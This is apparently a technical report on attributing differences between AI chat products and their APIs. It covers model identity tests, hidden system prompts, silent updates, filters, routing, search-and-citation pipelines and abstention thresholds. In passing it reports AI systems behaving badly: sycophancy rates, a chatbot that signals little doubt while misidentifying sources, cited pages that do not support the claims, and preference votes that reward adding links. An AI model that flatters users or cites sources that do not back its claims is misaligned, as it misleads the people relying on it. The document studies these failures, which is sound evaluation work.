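These comparisons depend on the vendors' descriptions of which model they serve. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API name that Kirgis and colleagues used for GPT-5 "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". Wang and colleagues matched each product to the closest API name they could find and treat the possibility that the product and the API used different checkpoints as a central limitation.

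If vendor A's product runs a different checkpoint from its API, the 27-point gap in the invented example includes the difference between the two checkpoints. The tester would then know that the API's model mostly avoids the failure, but not whether the product's instructions, filters or routing cause it.

A shared model name is weak evidence that two products run the same configuration. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports the scores various models gave a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web score had dropped to 5.5. Because the API score was stable, the change was presumably on the web side, where a new checkpoint, new instructions or a new filter could have caused it.

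Using an unofficial API can make it even harder to separate the model from the product. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they send the requests. It identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers tested. Of the 24 reseller endpoints tested (addresses to which developers send requests), 11 failed a test designed to recognise the model from its answers. Anyone who compared the Gemini app with one of these services could have concluded that the model was weak and that Google's product was correcting it.

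### Comparing two sets of answers

An *identity test* is a statistical test of whether two access points serve the same model. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the test compares many answers from each access point to check whether they vary in the same way.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind that needs only the text of the answers. It has four steps:

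1. The tester sends the same prompts to access points A and B, with the same settings, and collects several answers to each prompt. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia.
2. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same word or piece of a word.
3. The program averages these similarities for pairs within A, pairs within B, and pairs with one answer from each. The distance between A and B is the average within A, plus the average within B, minus twice the average between them.
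4. The program mixes all the answers together, relabels them at random as A or B, and calculates the distance again. It does this hundreds of times. If A and B serve the same model, the labels are arbitrary, and the real distance should look like the shuffled ones. If it is larger than 95% of them, the tester concludes that the two access points differ.

Suppose answers within A match at 30% of positions, as do answers within B, but answers from different access points match at 22%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16. If 95% of the shuffled distances are below 0.05, chance is a poor explanation for a distance of 0.16.

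In simulations, the test typically detected about 77% of the altered models with ten answers per prompt. The alterations included storing the weights with less numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, and adding a statistical watermark to its text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and found that 11 differed from the published weights.

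The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be anything from a different model to a slight adjustment of the same one. A little additional training was often enough to produce a positive result, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The tester also collects many answers to each prompt, perhaps 100, from a trusted copy of the model, then scores every answer by how highly the trusted copy would have ranked its words. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of the trusted answers. Over many prompts, about a tenth of the API's answers should fall in the lowest tenth, another tenth in the next, and so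 on.

This test requires detailed output from the trusted copy, so Zhu and colleagues designed it for models with public weights. It isn't suitable for an outsider trying to find out what runs inside ChatGPT or Gemini. It also treats both hidden instructions and a different model as deviations, which makes sense for a customer who wants exactly the advertised configuration but doesn't help someone trying to separate a model from its instructions.

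### False alarms from hidden instructions

A system prompt changes the probability of the words that follow it, even when the weights stay the same. If it makes an answer begin with a different word, the rest of the answer is likely to change too, and will no longer match, position by position, text generated without that prompt. A tester could then accuse an honest provider of swapping the model.

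*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It compared each of five models with public weights to itself, with and without a system prompt. The three prompts were a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. This gave 15 comparisons. The weights never changed, so every reported difference in identity was a false alarm.

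| Test | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' text comparison | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Zhu and colleagues' ranking test | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| AgentProv | 1 of 15 | 7% |

A blank space alone was enough to cause false alarms in the text comparison for three of the five models.

The paper's own test, AgentProv, compares which tools models choose rather than how they word their answers. In one of its 20 scenarios, the model has to schedule a meeting using any of four equivalent tools, such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". Training leaves models with different habits in such choices. The tester runs each scenario 50 times with the tools in random order, counts the choices and uses shuffling to decide whether two sets of counts differ. A short system prompt may change how a model phrases its reply but seldom changes which of the equivalent tools it picks.

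The test still distinguished all 630 possible pairs among 36 models, as did the two text-based tests. The 7% false-alarm rate is less certain, because one false alarm in 15 comparisons is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. In a further experiment with six models, AgentProv gave no false alarms with a prompt about safety and two with instructions for a software agent. Longer instructions about using tools can evidently affect which tool a model chooses.

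AgentProv is more useful for checking an API than for comparing an API with a chatbot, because the tester has to supply the list of tools, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used it to compare OpenAI's own API with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors, and found no difference for any of nine OpenAI models. That is mildly reassuring about the results of Kirgis and colleagues, who reached OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, although the two ChatGPT-specific versions in that study were not among the nine.

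Outsiders can use a text-based test in a chat window to check whether a product and its API answer differently. But the product almost certainly has a system prompt, which could explain a difference, so finding one would reveal little. Finding no difference would be more informative, since it would show that the two answer those prompts in much the same way. That result is unlikely, though, on questions where their failure rates differ widely. In practice, outsiders still rely on the vendor's word that the product and the API use the same model.

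Testers can at least check whether an API adds hidden instructions. Many APIs report how many tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) they received. If the model's tokeniser is public, the tester can calculate how many tokens the question should take and compare the two numbers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% deviated from the official format. Some used fewer tokens than expected, but nine consistently used more, by between 1 and 25 tokens, which makes those nine poor stand-ins for the model alone.

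### Silent updates

A comparison can also go wrong because the model changes partway through. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from mid-August obtained by the creators of SpiralBench, the benchmark their study was based on. In August, GPT-5's score for negative behaviour was roughly ten times its score for positive behaviour. By October, the positive score was higher by a similar factor, although the endpoint's name had not changed.

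A change in the testing method could have produced such a reversal, but this is less likely because GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, with the same 14 opening messages and the same AI model as grader. The GPT-5 endpoint itself had probably changed. Anyone who tested ChatGPT in October and relied on API results from August for comparison would have mistaken the effect of the update for an effect of the product.

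Large-scale monitoring suggests that changes of some kind are fairly common. Some APIs report the probability the model assigned to each word, and even a small update will shift these numbers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints from seven providers, but there was no independent record to compare them with.

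Where an API doesn't report probabilities, a tester can look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly divided between two next words. A tiny change in the model can noticeably shift how often each word appears, so very short answers are enough to detect it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents this method, tests it on 131 endpoints, and reports that it costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives.

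For a comparison between product and API, a fixed set of ordinary questions may be more practical, since a tester can also type them into a chat window. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system for monitoring APIs that uses a fixed set of prompts and adds up the evidence of a change as new answers arrive. Its statistical method lets the tester check the results at any point and stop, without the added risk of a false alarm that this would create in an ordinary test. A tester could ask the questions through both the product and the API at the start and end of the study. If the answers changed on only one side, the tester would need to run the comparison again.

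### Testing the system prompt

Once a tester has traced a gap to the product, the system prompt is the easiest part to examine. The tester adds a circulated copy of the prompt to the API request and repeats the questions. If vendor A's failure rate rose from 12% to nearly 40%, the prompt would probably be enough to cause the failure, and removing one sentence at a time could show which part was responsible. If the rate stayed at 12%, the prompt could still be the cause, because the copy might lack the relevant sentence.

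Wang and colleagues added circulated prompts for five of their seven systems. The prompts made the API answers less consistent, and in this respect the API became about as variable as the products. They did not close the gap in accuracy. Across 45 combinations of system and benchmark, the average size of the difference between product and API went from 6.5 points to 6.4. (The individual results in the paper's appendix average to 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, which supports the same conclusion.)

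The lack of change on average doesn't mean that the prompts had no effect. In the sycophancy test, these were the shares of quarrels in which a model sided with the writer both times:

| System | API alone | API with circulated prompt | Consumer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32% | 44% | 29% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15% | 27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 24% | 34% |
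| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 44% | 33% |

The circulated system prompt brought the API's sycophancy close to the product's only for GPT 5.4 Thinking. It made Gemini more sycophantic than its product and moved Claude Opus further from its product's level. System prompts can change sycophancy by as much as 30 points, but either the circulated copies differ from the real ones or other parts of the products counteract them.

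### Testing default settings

A product and an API can run the same model with different settings for randomness or reasoning time. Wang and colleagues varied these settings for four models on two benchmarks. Changing the randomness made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight comparisons, while changing the reasoning time did in one of eight, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points.

This is good evidence that such settings matter little on those two benchmarks, but the product and API differed by only 2.4 points on average there. The researchers did not vary the settings on WinoGrande or the sycophancy test, where they had found the largest differences. An investigator should test the settings on the questions that produce the gap.

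### Testing for topic filters

A filter that reacts to a topic should affect even harmless questions on that topic. To test whether a filter blocked Copilot's answer about the Frosta case, a tester could write pairs of questions that differ only in the accusation, for example one about a doctor accused of abusing patients and one about a doctor accused of tax fraud. If the product refuses only the questions about abuse and the API answers both, a filter in the product is a strong possibility. Identical wording in every refusal would add to the evidence. Hidden instructions to avoid the topic could still produce the same pattern.

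Some vendors also offer their filtering technology as a separate service. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks which Wikipedia pages OpenAI's moderation service and its GPT models flag over time, by subject. A tester could send such a service both the questions the product refused and the ones it answered, and see whether it flags the refused ones more often. That would suggest that a filter caused the refusals, but outsiders don't know whether the consumer product uses the same filter with the same thresholds.

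A question's topic can also affect which product features switch on. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions from patients to ChatGPT's health feature, which is meant to switch on for personal health questions. They selected the feature by hand each time, but it activated for only 42 questions. The other eight were all about someone else's health. Two testers who asked about the same symptoms could therefore reach different versions of the product if one wrote "my chest hurts" and the other "my father's chest hurts".

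### Testing account tiers and routing

To test the effect of a subscription, a tester asks the free and paid versions the same questions on the same days. The tester should also select the same model in both where possible. If the models differ, a difference in results could come from the plan, the model, or both.

A tester's choice of plan can even reverse the apparent effect of a product. In April 2026, Pu and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the API for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default for everyone, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which only subscribers could use. With GPT-5.3, 76% of ChatGPT's answers asked the user for more information, against 54% through the API. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%, so a free user and a subscriber using GPT-5.4 would have reached opposite conclusions about whether ChatGPT asks more questions than the API. The medical content of the answers differed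 much less between ChatGPT and the API.

Routing is harder to test because an outsider can't choose the route. An outsider can, however, repeat the questions from several accounts with the same plan. Wang and colleagues did this with the bias test, using three accounts for each product they checked and collecting about 600 answers per account. For Claude and Gemini, the accounts differed by about one point or less. One ChatGPT account scored 90.7% and the other two scored 93.9% and 93.8%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Large differences between accounts therefore seem unlikely on that test, at least within one plan.

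This method would miss a router that chooses a model separately for each question. A tester can look for one by asking the same question many times and examining the individual answers as well as the average. For example, Grok's average web score of 5.5 for the pseudo-scientific claim came from a mixture of zeros and partial credit. Switching between two models or configurations could produce that split, but so could a single model whose answers vary from run to run. If the product lets users choose a model by name, the tester can repeat the question with that choice fixed. If the split then disappears, routing becomes the better explanation.

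## Tracing a failure to search and citation

When Gemini credited CBC News for its account of the Los Angeles fires but linked to no CBC page, the fault could have arisen at any of several points, each of which would leave different traces. The system may not have searched. It may have searched and missed CBC's article, or found the article and written the answer from something else. It may also have used the article without citing it, or cited it with a link that didn't appear on the screen.

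| Stage | What an outsider can observe | Design choices it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | A search notice, or a search call in the API's response | When the model may or must search |
| Finding the right page | Whether a page known to hold the answer appears among the sources | Search queries, index, ranking, access to publishers' sites |
| Using the page | Whether the answer contains details that only that page has | How much text the model receives, and how far it relies on memory |
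| Citing the page | Whether the answer credits a page that the search returned | Citation instructions and training |
| Showing a working link | Whether the link opens the cited page | Who writes the address (software or the model), and what the interface displays |

A tester can't tell from the overall success rate which stage is weak. Suppose system A searches for only half of its questions, but cites a suitable page 80% of the time when it does. System B always searches, but cites a suitable page only 40% of the time. Both give a suitable citation in 40% of their answers, but A needs to search more often, while B needs to search or cite better. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) makes the same point in general form. To tell A from B, a tester needs evidence about the individual stages.

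### Whether the system searched

In many systems, the model decides whether to search. According to Google's developer guide, when the search tool is on, Gemini first determines whether a search could improve the answer. Perplexity's API model, Sonar, always searches.

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured how often models searched by using search logs, the lists of visited pages that an API returns with an answer. Their data came from LMArena, a website that shows users two models' answers to the same question. In March and April 2025, the site's users asked about 7,000 questions, which went through APIs to 11 models with search switched on. That produced about 14,000 answers:

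| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| No page visits in the log | 1,242 (24%) | 817 (34%) | 120 (2%) |
| No citation | 1,309 (25%) | 2,198 (92%) | 663 (11%) |

These counts can roughly separate failures to search from failures to cite. Strauss and colleagues accepted a citation only if the page appeared in the log, so every answer with an empty log also counts as uncited. Subtracting those answers leaves 1,577 in which Gemini searched, and 1,381 of them (88%) had no citation. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 67 of 4,030 (2%).

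So the decision to search explains very little of this gap. If Gemini had searched as often as GPT-4o but kept its own citing habits, about 90% of its answers would still have had no citation. If it had kept its own search rate but cited like GPT-4o, the figure would have been about 35%. This counts against the theory that Gemini's missing links come mainly from saving money on searches, at least through the API. (The 92% itself needs a correction, because of how Google's API delivers links.)

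A year later, a different vendor's model showed the opposite pattern. In July 2026 Nguyen and colleagues supplemented their audit of consumer products by sending the same mental health questions to three APIs, 380 requests to each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini searched in 50.3% of requests, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 88.2% and Sonar in 100%. GPT-5.4 mini gave no citation in 49.7% of its answers, exactly the share in which it didn't search, so the failure to search accounts for all of its missing citations.

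Whether a model searched depended heavily on the wording of the request. Half of the requests ended with "List your sources". Adding that sentence raised GPT-5.4 mini's search rate from 12% to 88% and Gemini's from 81% to 95%, so the gap between them was 69 points without it and 7 points with it. If the broadcasters' opening request for a named publisher's sources also makes models search more, it is less likely to have caused Gemini's missing links, although asking for one publisher may work differently from asking for any source.

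ChatGPT itself left only 14.5% of answers without citations. Nguyen and colleagues think much of the tendency to cite comes from OpenAI's product, but the product may run a different model that searches more.

The choice of questions matters too. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) recorded a search for 98.6% of 587 prompts on ChatGPT, 99.7% of 602 on Google and all 602 on Perplexity. At rates this high, skipped searches can explain hardly any of the difference between those vendors' citations. A tester needs to measure the search rate on the same questions that produced the gap, through the same access point.

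### Whether it found the right page

Most questions have many suitable sources, which makes it hard to say that a search missed the right one. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University avoided this problem in February 2025 by choosing questions with one right answer. It took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked eight AI search tools for the headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up the original article within the first three results.

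The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, reported that more than 60% of answers were wrong overall, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. Its tendency to decline may come from training, and declining lowers the error rate without improving search. The vendors have since replaced most of these systems, so the figures are out of date, but the design of the test is still useful.

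The test included a *natural experiment*, a comparison between conditions that the researchers did not create. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. Some of the 20 publishers allowed a given crawler and others did not. If access were the main problem, a tool should have identified articles from the publishers that allowed its crawler and declined to answer about the rest.

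Permission to crawl a publisher's site didn't reliably predict whether a chatbot could identify its articles. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked its crawler. Perplexity's free version identified all ten from National Geographic, which also blocked its crawler and kept the articles behind a paywall. Ten publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer in the whole test. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner had a content deal with the company, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. No publisher blocked Copilot's crawler, so a lack of permission can't explain why Copilot declined to answer so often.

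One reason for the mismatch is that a crawler's permissions don't reliably show what a system can read. USA Today refused ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of its article on Yahoo News. A system may also find long quotations from a blocked article on other pages. A crawler can also ignore robots.txt, which can't enforce a refusal, and the Tow Center suspected Perplexity of doing this. Conversely, a publisher whose robots.txt admits a crawler may block it with separate software that the Tow Center could not detect.

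Permission to crawl a page makes it available, but the system still has to search for it. Some of Gemini's failures came before any search, when it declined to discuss excerpts that seemed to be about politics. Publishers also didn't choose their crawler policies at random. If large publishers refuse crawlers more often and other sites copy their articles more often, then articles from publishers that refuse will be easier to identify than they would be if policies were random.

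A better version of the experiment would compare two tools on the same publishers. Some publishers allow access to OpenAI but block Perplexity, and others do the reverse. If each tool did relatively better on the publishers that allowed it access, neither differences between publishers nor one tool's greater overall skill could explain the result. The experiment would also need repeated runs, since the Tow Center tested each excerpt only once per tool.

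In 2026, robots.txt was still an unreliable guide to which sites an AI system would cite. In *What Drives AI Citations*, Chen and Koudas (2026) found that 7.1% of the pages cited by OpenAI's model came from sites that refuse OpenAI's search crawler. For Gemini, 19.9% of cited pages came from sites that refuse Google's. Chen and Koudas read the robots.txt files after collecting the citations, so some sites may have started refusing the crawlers after they were cited.

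An assistant may miss an open page because it searches with the wrong query. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about home internet service to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano through the API, 13 times each, and recorded its searches. The model typically split a question into about four queries, kept 43% of the user's words and, in 28% of the queries, added a brand the user hadn't mentioned. Its queries for the same question overlapped by less than 3% between two runs on the same day. Of the pages it retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. A place in Google's top three, which the Tow Center's articles had, is therefore weak evidence that an assistant's own search will return an article.

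Vendors' searches also differ from one another. Tannenbaum, whose company monitors AI citations, compared the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for the same 15 commercial prompts. In 85% of the comparisons between two systems, the two cited no page in common. The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few prompts, and the systems may have retrieved some of the same pages but cited different ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two vendors' models work from the same material.

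Sometimes an irrelevant citation suggests why the system failed. When Nguyen and colleagues asked about medicines for anxiety, one answer linked to a dozen Mayo Clinic pages and to Wikipedia's entry on mayonnaise. A question about diagnosing depression, for which psychiatrists use a manual called the DSM, brought up the fragrance company DSM-Firmenich. These names resemble the right ones in spelling but not in meaning, which strongly suggests a fault in how the search matches text.

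Publishers, unlike other outsiders, can test this stage by putting up a page with a detail that appears nowhere else, asking an assistant about it, and checking their server log for a visit. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) recommends such logs because the visit comes before the answer and doesn't depend on what the answer says. If the assistant fetches the page but leaves out the detail, the fault lies after retrieval. If it doesn't visit, the fault is harder to locate, since some systems read from a stored copy.

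### Whether it used and cited the page

Strauss and colleagues define the *attribution gap* as the number of relevant pages a system visited minus the number it cited. They treat every page in the log as relevant. The median Sonar answer involved ten visits and five citations, the median Gemini answer four visits and no citations, and the median GPT-4o answer two visits and two citations.

Because some questions call for more sources than others, they also estimated the gap for a typical question about current affairs. They multiplied the probability that an answer leaves any page uncited by the expected number of uncited pages when it does, which gave 3.1 pages for Sonar, 3.0 for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT-4o. Sonar left pages uncited in 99% of answers and Gemini in 70%, but Gemini left more pages uncited when it left any. Gemini's percentage is lower partly because it sometimes didn't search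 and so had no pages to leave uncited. A gap of zero can therefore mean that a system credited all its sources or that it didn't search, so investigators should also check how often it searches.

LMArena sent each question to two models, so Strauss and colleagues could compare answers to identical queries. For each pair, they related the difference in citations to the difference in pages visited, controlling for topic, length and the identity of the rival. A score of 0.4 means that visiting ten more pages than the rival is associated with four more citations. The 11 models scored between 0.19 and 0.45, and the lowest and highest scores both came from versions of Sonar. Scores varied much more among one vendor's models than between vendors, so Strauss and colleagues conclude that the design of the search system matters more than which vendor makes it.

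However, the score also depends on the rival's citations, so a model can score high without citing anything. One Gemini model scored about 0.43, among the highest, although Gemini models almost never cited anything. Suppose Gemini always visits four pages and cites none. On one question its rival visits four pages and cites two, and on another the rival visits ten and cites five. From the first question to the second, Gemini's lead in pages falls by six and its lead in citations falls by three, which gives it a score of 0.5. The range from 0.19 to 0.45 is therefore weak evidence of how well each model cites the pages it visits.

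### Logs that leave pages out

GPT-4o's gap may be tiny because OpenAI's API listed only the pages that the answer cited. Strauss and colleagues think this is more likely than the model having credited nearly everything it read, for two reasons. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages that weren't in the log, so either the log was incomplete or the model had recalled those addresses from training. They also saw far more visits in a limited check of OpenAI's search on its website. If GPT-4o read ten pages per question, as Sonar did, its typical gap would be eight instead of zero.

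Later evidence makes filtering more plausible. By 2026 OpenAI's API could return a fuller list of sources, and Chen and Koudas found that GPT-5.4 nano consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Their study tested a different model on different questions, so it can't be used to correct the 2025 figure, but it shows that a modern OpenAI system can read many pages that don't appear in its citations.

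Mehri and colleagues had to withdraw a study because of a similar problem. They had planned to compare the pages a search system finds with the pages it shows. They took the "search_results" field in Perplexity's API to be the pages found, and planned to use Google's AI Overviews for the pages shown. But in every response they had, "search_results" was identical to the list of citations. It included no pages that Perplexity had found but not cited, so they had nothing to compare. Their company's first study of these responses had noted the overlap as a limitation, but later internal documents omitted the limitation and cited the study as proof that a retrieval record existed.

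A simple check would catch such errors. In a genuine record of retrieval, every cited page should appear in the list, and the list should usually also contain pages that the answer didn't cite. Here is how four access points compare, using 2026 data from Mehri and colleagues and from Chen and Koudas:

| Access point | Pages listed as found | How the list relates to the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar API | 1,150 in 77 responses | Identical |
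| Gemini API | 741 in 179 responses | Identical |
| ChatGPT's website, through a data provider | 1,481 in 180 responses | Contains 5 of the 604 cited pages |
| OpenAI's API | 26 per question | Contains every cited page and many others |

Only OpenAI's API passes. Passing doesn't prove that a list is complete, but a tester can't use a list that fails as a record of what the system read. Someone who trusted the list from ChatGPT's website would calculate that ChatGPT cites 5 of 1,481 retrieved pages, or 0.3%. The API figures give 3 of 26, or about 12%.

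The Perplexity result also suggests that Sonar's five uncited pages may have been presented to users as citations. Strauss and colleagues counted the sources that the answer's text referred to. If their log was the same kind of list that Mehri and colleagues examined, Perplexity presented all ten pages as citations, but the text referred to only five. Whether that is poor attribution depends on whether users see the full list.

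Even a complete log would not show which pages shaped the answer. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of the brands GPT-5.4 nano mentioned unprompted appeared on none of the pages it cited. Many of them probably came from its training data, although some could have come from pages it read but didn't cite. Zhang, He and Yao tried to estimate directly how much an answer draws on a page, using a score based on how often, how early and how widely the answer refers to the page, and how much wording they share. ChatGPT cited fewer pages than Google or Perplexity but scored about four times as high per page. Some of that difference may come from the way the score is calculated, because an answer with few citations tends to refer to each page in more of its paragraphs.

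The cleanest way to test citation separately from search is to remove retrieval. Chen and Koudas turned search off, gave models the same eight sources for each of 100 questions, and rotated the order. OpenAI's model cited a given source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. Google's Gemini cited it 57% to 59% of the time in every position. A poor ranking of search results would therefore harm OpenAI's citations more than Google's.

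An investigator can use the same method on a gap between vendors. If vendor A cites badly in ordinary use but as well as vendor B when both models receive the same pages, the problem probably lies in A's search or product. If A still cites badly with those pages, its model is the most likely cause.

### Whether the reader got a working link

Two audits from the summer of 2026 seem to disagree about how often Perplexity answers without citations. Nguyen and colleagues found that 0.3% of its answers had no citations, while Chen and Koudas found that 95.8% had none.

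Nguyen and colleagues used Perplexity's free website and recorded every link they could see, including those in pop-ups and source lists. Only one of 380 answers had no links. Their instructions were to repeat a question up to five times if no sources appeared, so the share of answers without sources may have been higher on the first attempt, but it can't have been near 96% unless nearly every question needed repeating. Chen and Koudas collected 58,590 answers from the Sonar API and counted the web addresses linked in each answer.

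Nguyen and colleagues also tested Perplexity's Sonar API on the same mental health questions and found that each of its 380 answers had a citation. They counted the citation data that the API returns alongside the text. Perplexity's product therefore does not appear to add citations that the API lacks.

That is very likely the explanation. Perplexity's API puts the links in separate fields and includes only bracketed numbers in the text, as a user describes in a post on the forum of Pickaxe, a platform that offers access to such models (*Display Perplexity Sonar citations in responses*). Pickaxe showed its users only the text, so they saw numbers without links. Anyone who looks for links in that text will find almost none.

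Chen and Koudas don't explain their figure, and they asked about home internet service instead of mental health, so this remains an inference. But their data fit it. The few Sonar answers that contained links averaged between six and seven each, which suggests that the system normally has sources to cite and occasionally writes them out in full. The stored responses could show whether this is right if they include the separate fields.

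The method of counting even reverses the ranking of vendors. Perplexity is by far the worst in Chen and Koudas's data, at 96% compared with 30.8% for ChatGPT and 15.6% for Gemini, but the best in Nguyen and colleagues' audit of the products. An investigator who started from the 96% could have spent weeks looking for a fault in Perplexity's search.

The same problem affects the 92% figure for Gemini in 2025. According to Google's guide, the Gemini API returns the sources as separate data and leaves it to developers to turn them into links. Strauss and colleagues counted only references in the text, so many of the 1,381 answers in which Gemini searched but seemed to cite nothing may have come with sources that nobody had inserted. The broadcasters, who used the Gemini app in the same spring, found no direct link in 42% of answers, which is still a high rate but less than half of 92%. The logs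 show that Gemini usually searched before giving an uncited answer, but not whether the model failed to credit its sources or the software around it failed to display them.

To separate those cases, a tester should save the whole API response and count the sources in the separate data, the references in the text, and the links a product user would see. If the sources are in the data but missing from the screen, the interface is at fault.

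A chatbot can also cite a link that doesn't work. In the Tow Center's test, Grok 3 gave citations that led to error pages for 154 of 200 prompts, sometimes even when it had identified the right article. A model that writes an address itself can easily invent one, which should rarely happen when software copies the address from a search result. So an invented link to a real article suggests that the vendor let the model write the link. Before drawing that conclusion, a tester should check a web archive, because a page that has moved or disappeared also gives an error.

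### Whether the page supports the claim

A working link to a relevant page can still mislead if the page doesn't say what the answer claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested this with 14 models, each running as a research agent that searched the web and wrote a report with citations. A program matched every citation to the sentences it seemed to cover and fetched the page. An AI model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts. These are four of the results:

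| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A test that counted only working links would rank GPT-5.4 slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.4 is 29 points behind on whether its citations support its claims. The models ran in the researchers' agent, not in the vendors' apps, so consumer interfaces can't have caused that gap.

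Some of the measured failures may come from the scoring. When a citation ended a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. A model that places one link after a long paragraph would fail on sentences the link was never meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain claims as failures, and the researchers calibrated it against only 50 to 100 manual reviews. The true support rates could well be higher, and the differences between vendors somewhat smaller.

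In a further experiment, Onweller and colleagues let the agent search more, raising its limit from 2 tool calls to 150. The share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. Whatever the reason, a vendor that sets its product to search more could make its citations less accurate without changing the model. An investigator who finds that one product's citations support its claims less often than another's should compare how many searches each product runs before blaming either model.

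Even a page that supports an answer can be a poor source. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A program that detects AI-written text flagged about 16% of the cited pages. An answer that reports such a page faithfully can still be wrong, and the fault then lies in which pages the search favours.

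Users are unlikely to catch these failures. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from search-enabled models. People preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. A vendor that trained its model on such votes would reward it for adding links, whether or not they supported the answer.

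## Tracing a failure to post-training

An outsider has to infer the effects of post-training from the answers alone, and wrong answers are a good place to start. A tester can sort the results into right, wrong and declined, and a simple theory explains how training might determine the share of each.

### The same knowledge, fourteen times the errors

Suppose systems A and B face the same 100 questions with search off, and their knowledge is identical. Each has a 95% chance of being right on 50 of the questions, a 50% chance on 30 and a 10% chance on 20. A answers everything. B answers only when its chance of being right is above 60%. These are the results to expect:

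| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 64.5 | 35.5 | 0 |
| System B | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |

A gets 50 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.9 = 35.5 questions wrong. B attempts only the 50 easy questions and gets 2.5 of them wrong. The fourteenfold gap comes entirely from the *threshold*, the level of confidence above which a system answers instead of abstaining. A tester would conclude that B knew far more if they counted only wrong answers, or that A did if they counted only right ones.

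Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect the threshold to a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so it is best to answer when confidence exceeds t and abstain otherwise. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, 3 points to 75% and 9 points to 90%. B's threshold of 60% is ideal for a penalty of 1.5 points, under which B would score 43.75 and A 11.25. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so guessing is always better than abstaining, and A scores 64.5 to B's 47.5.

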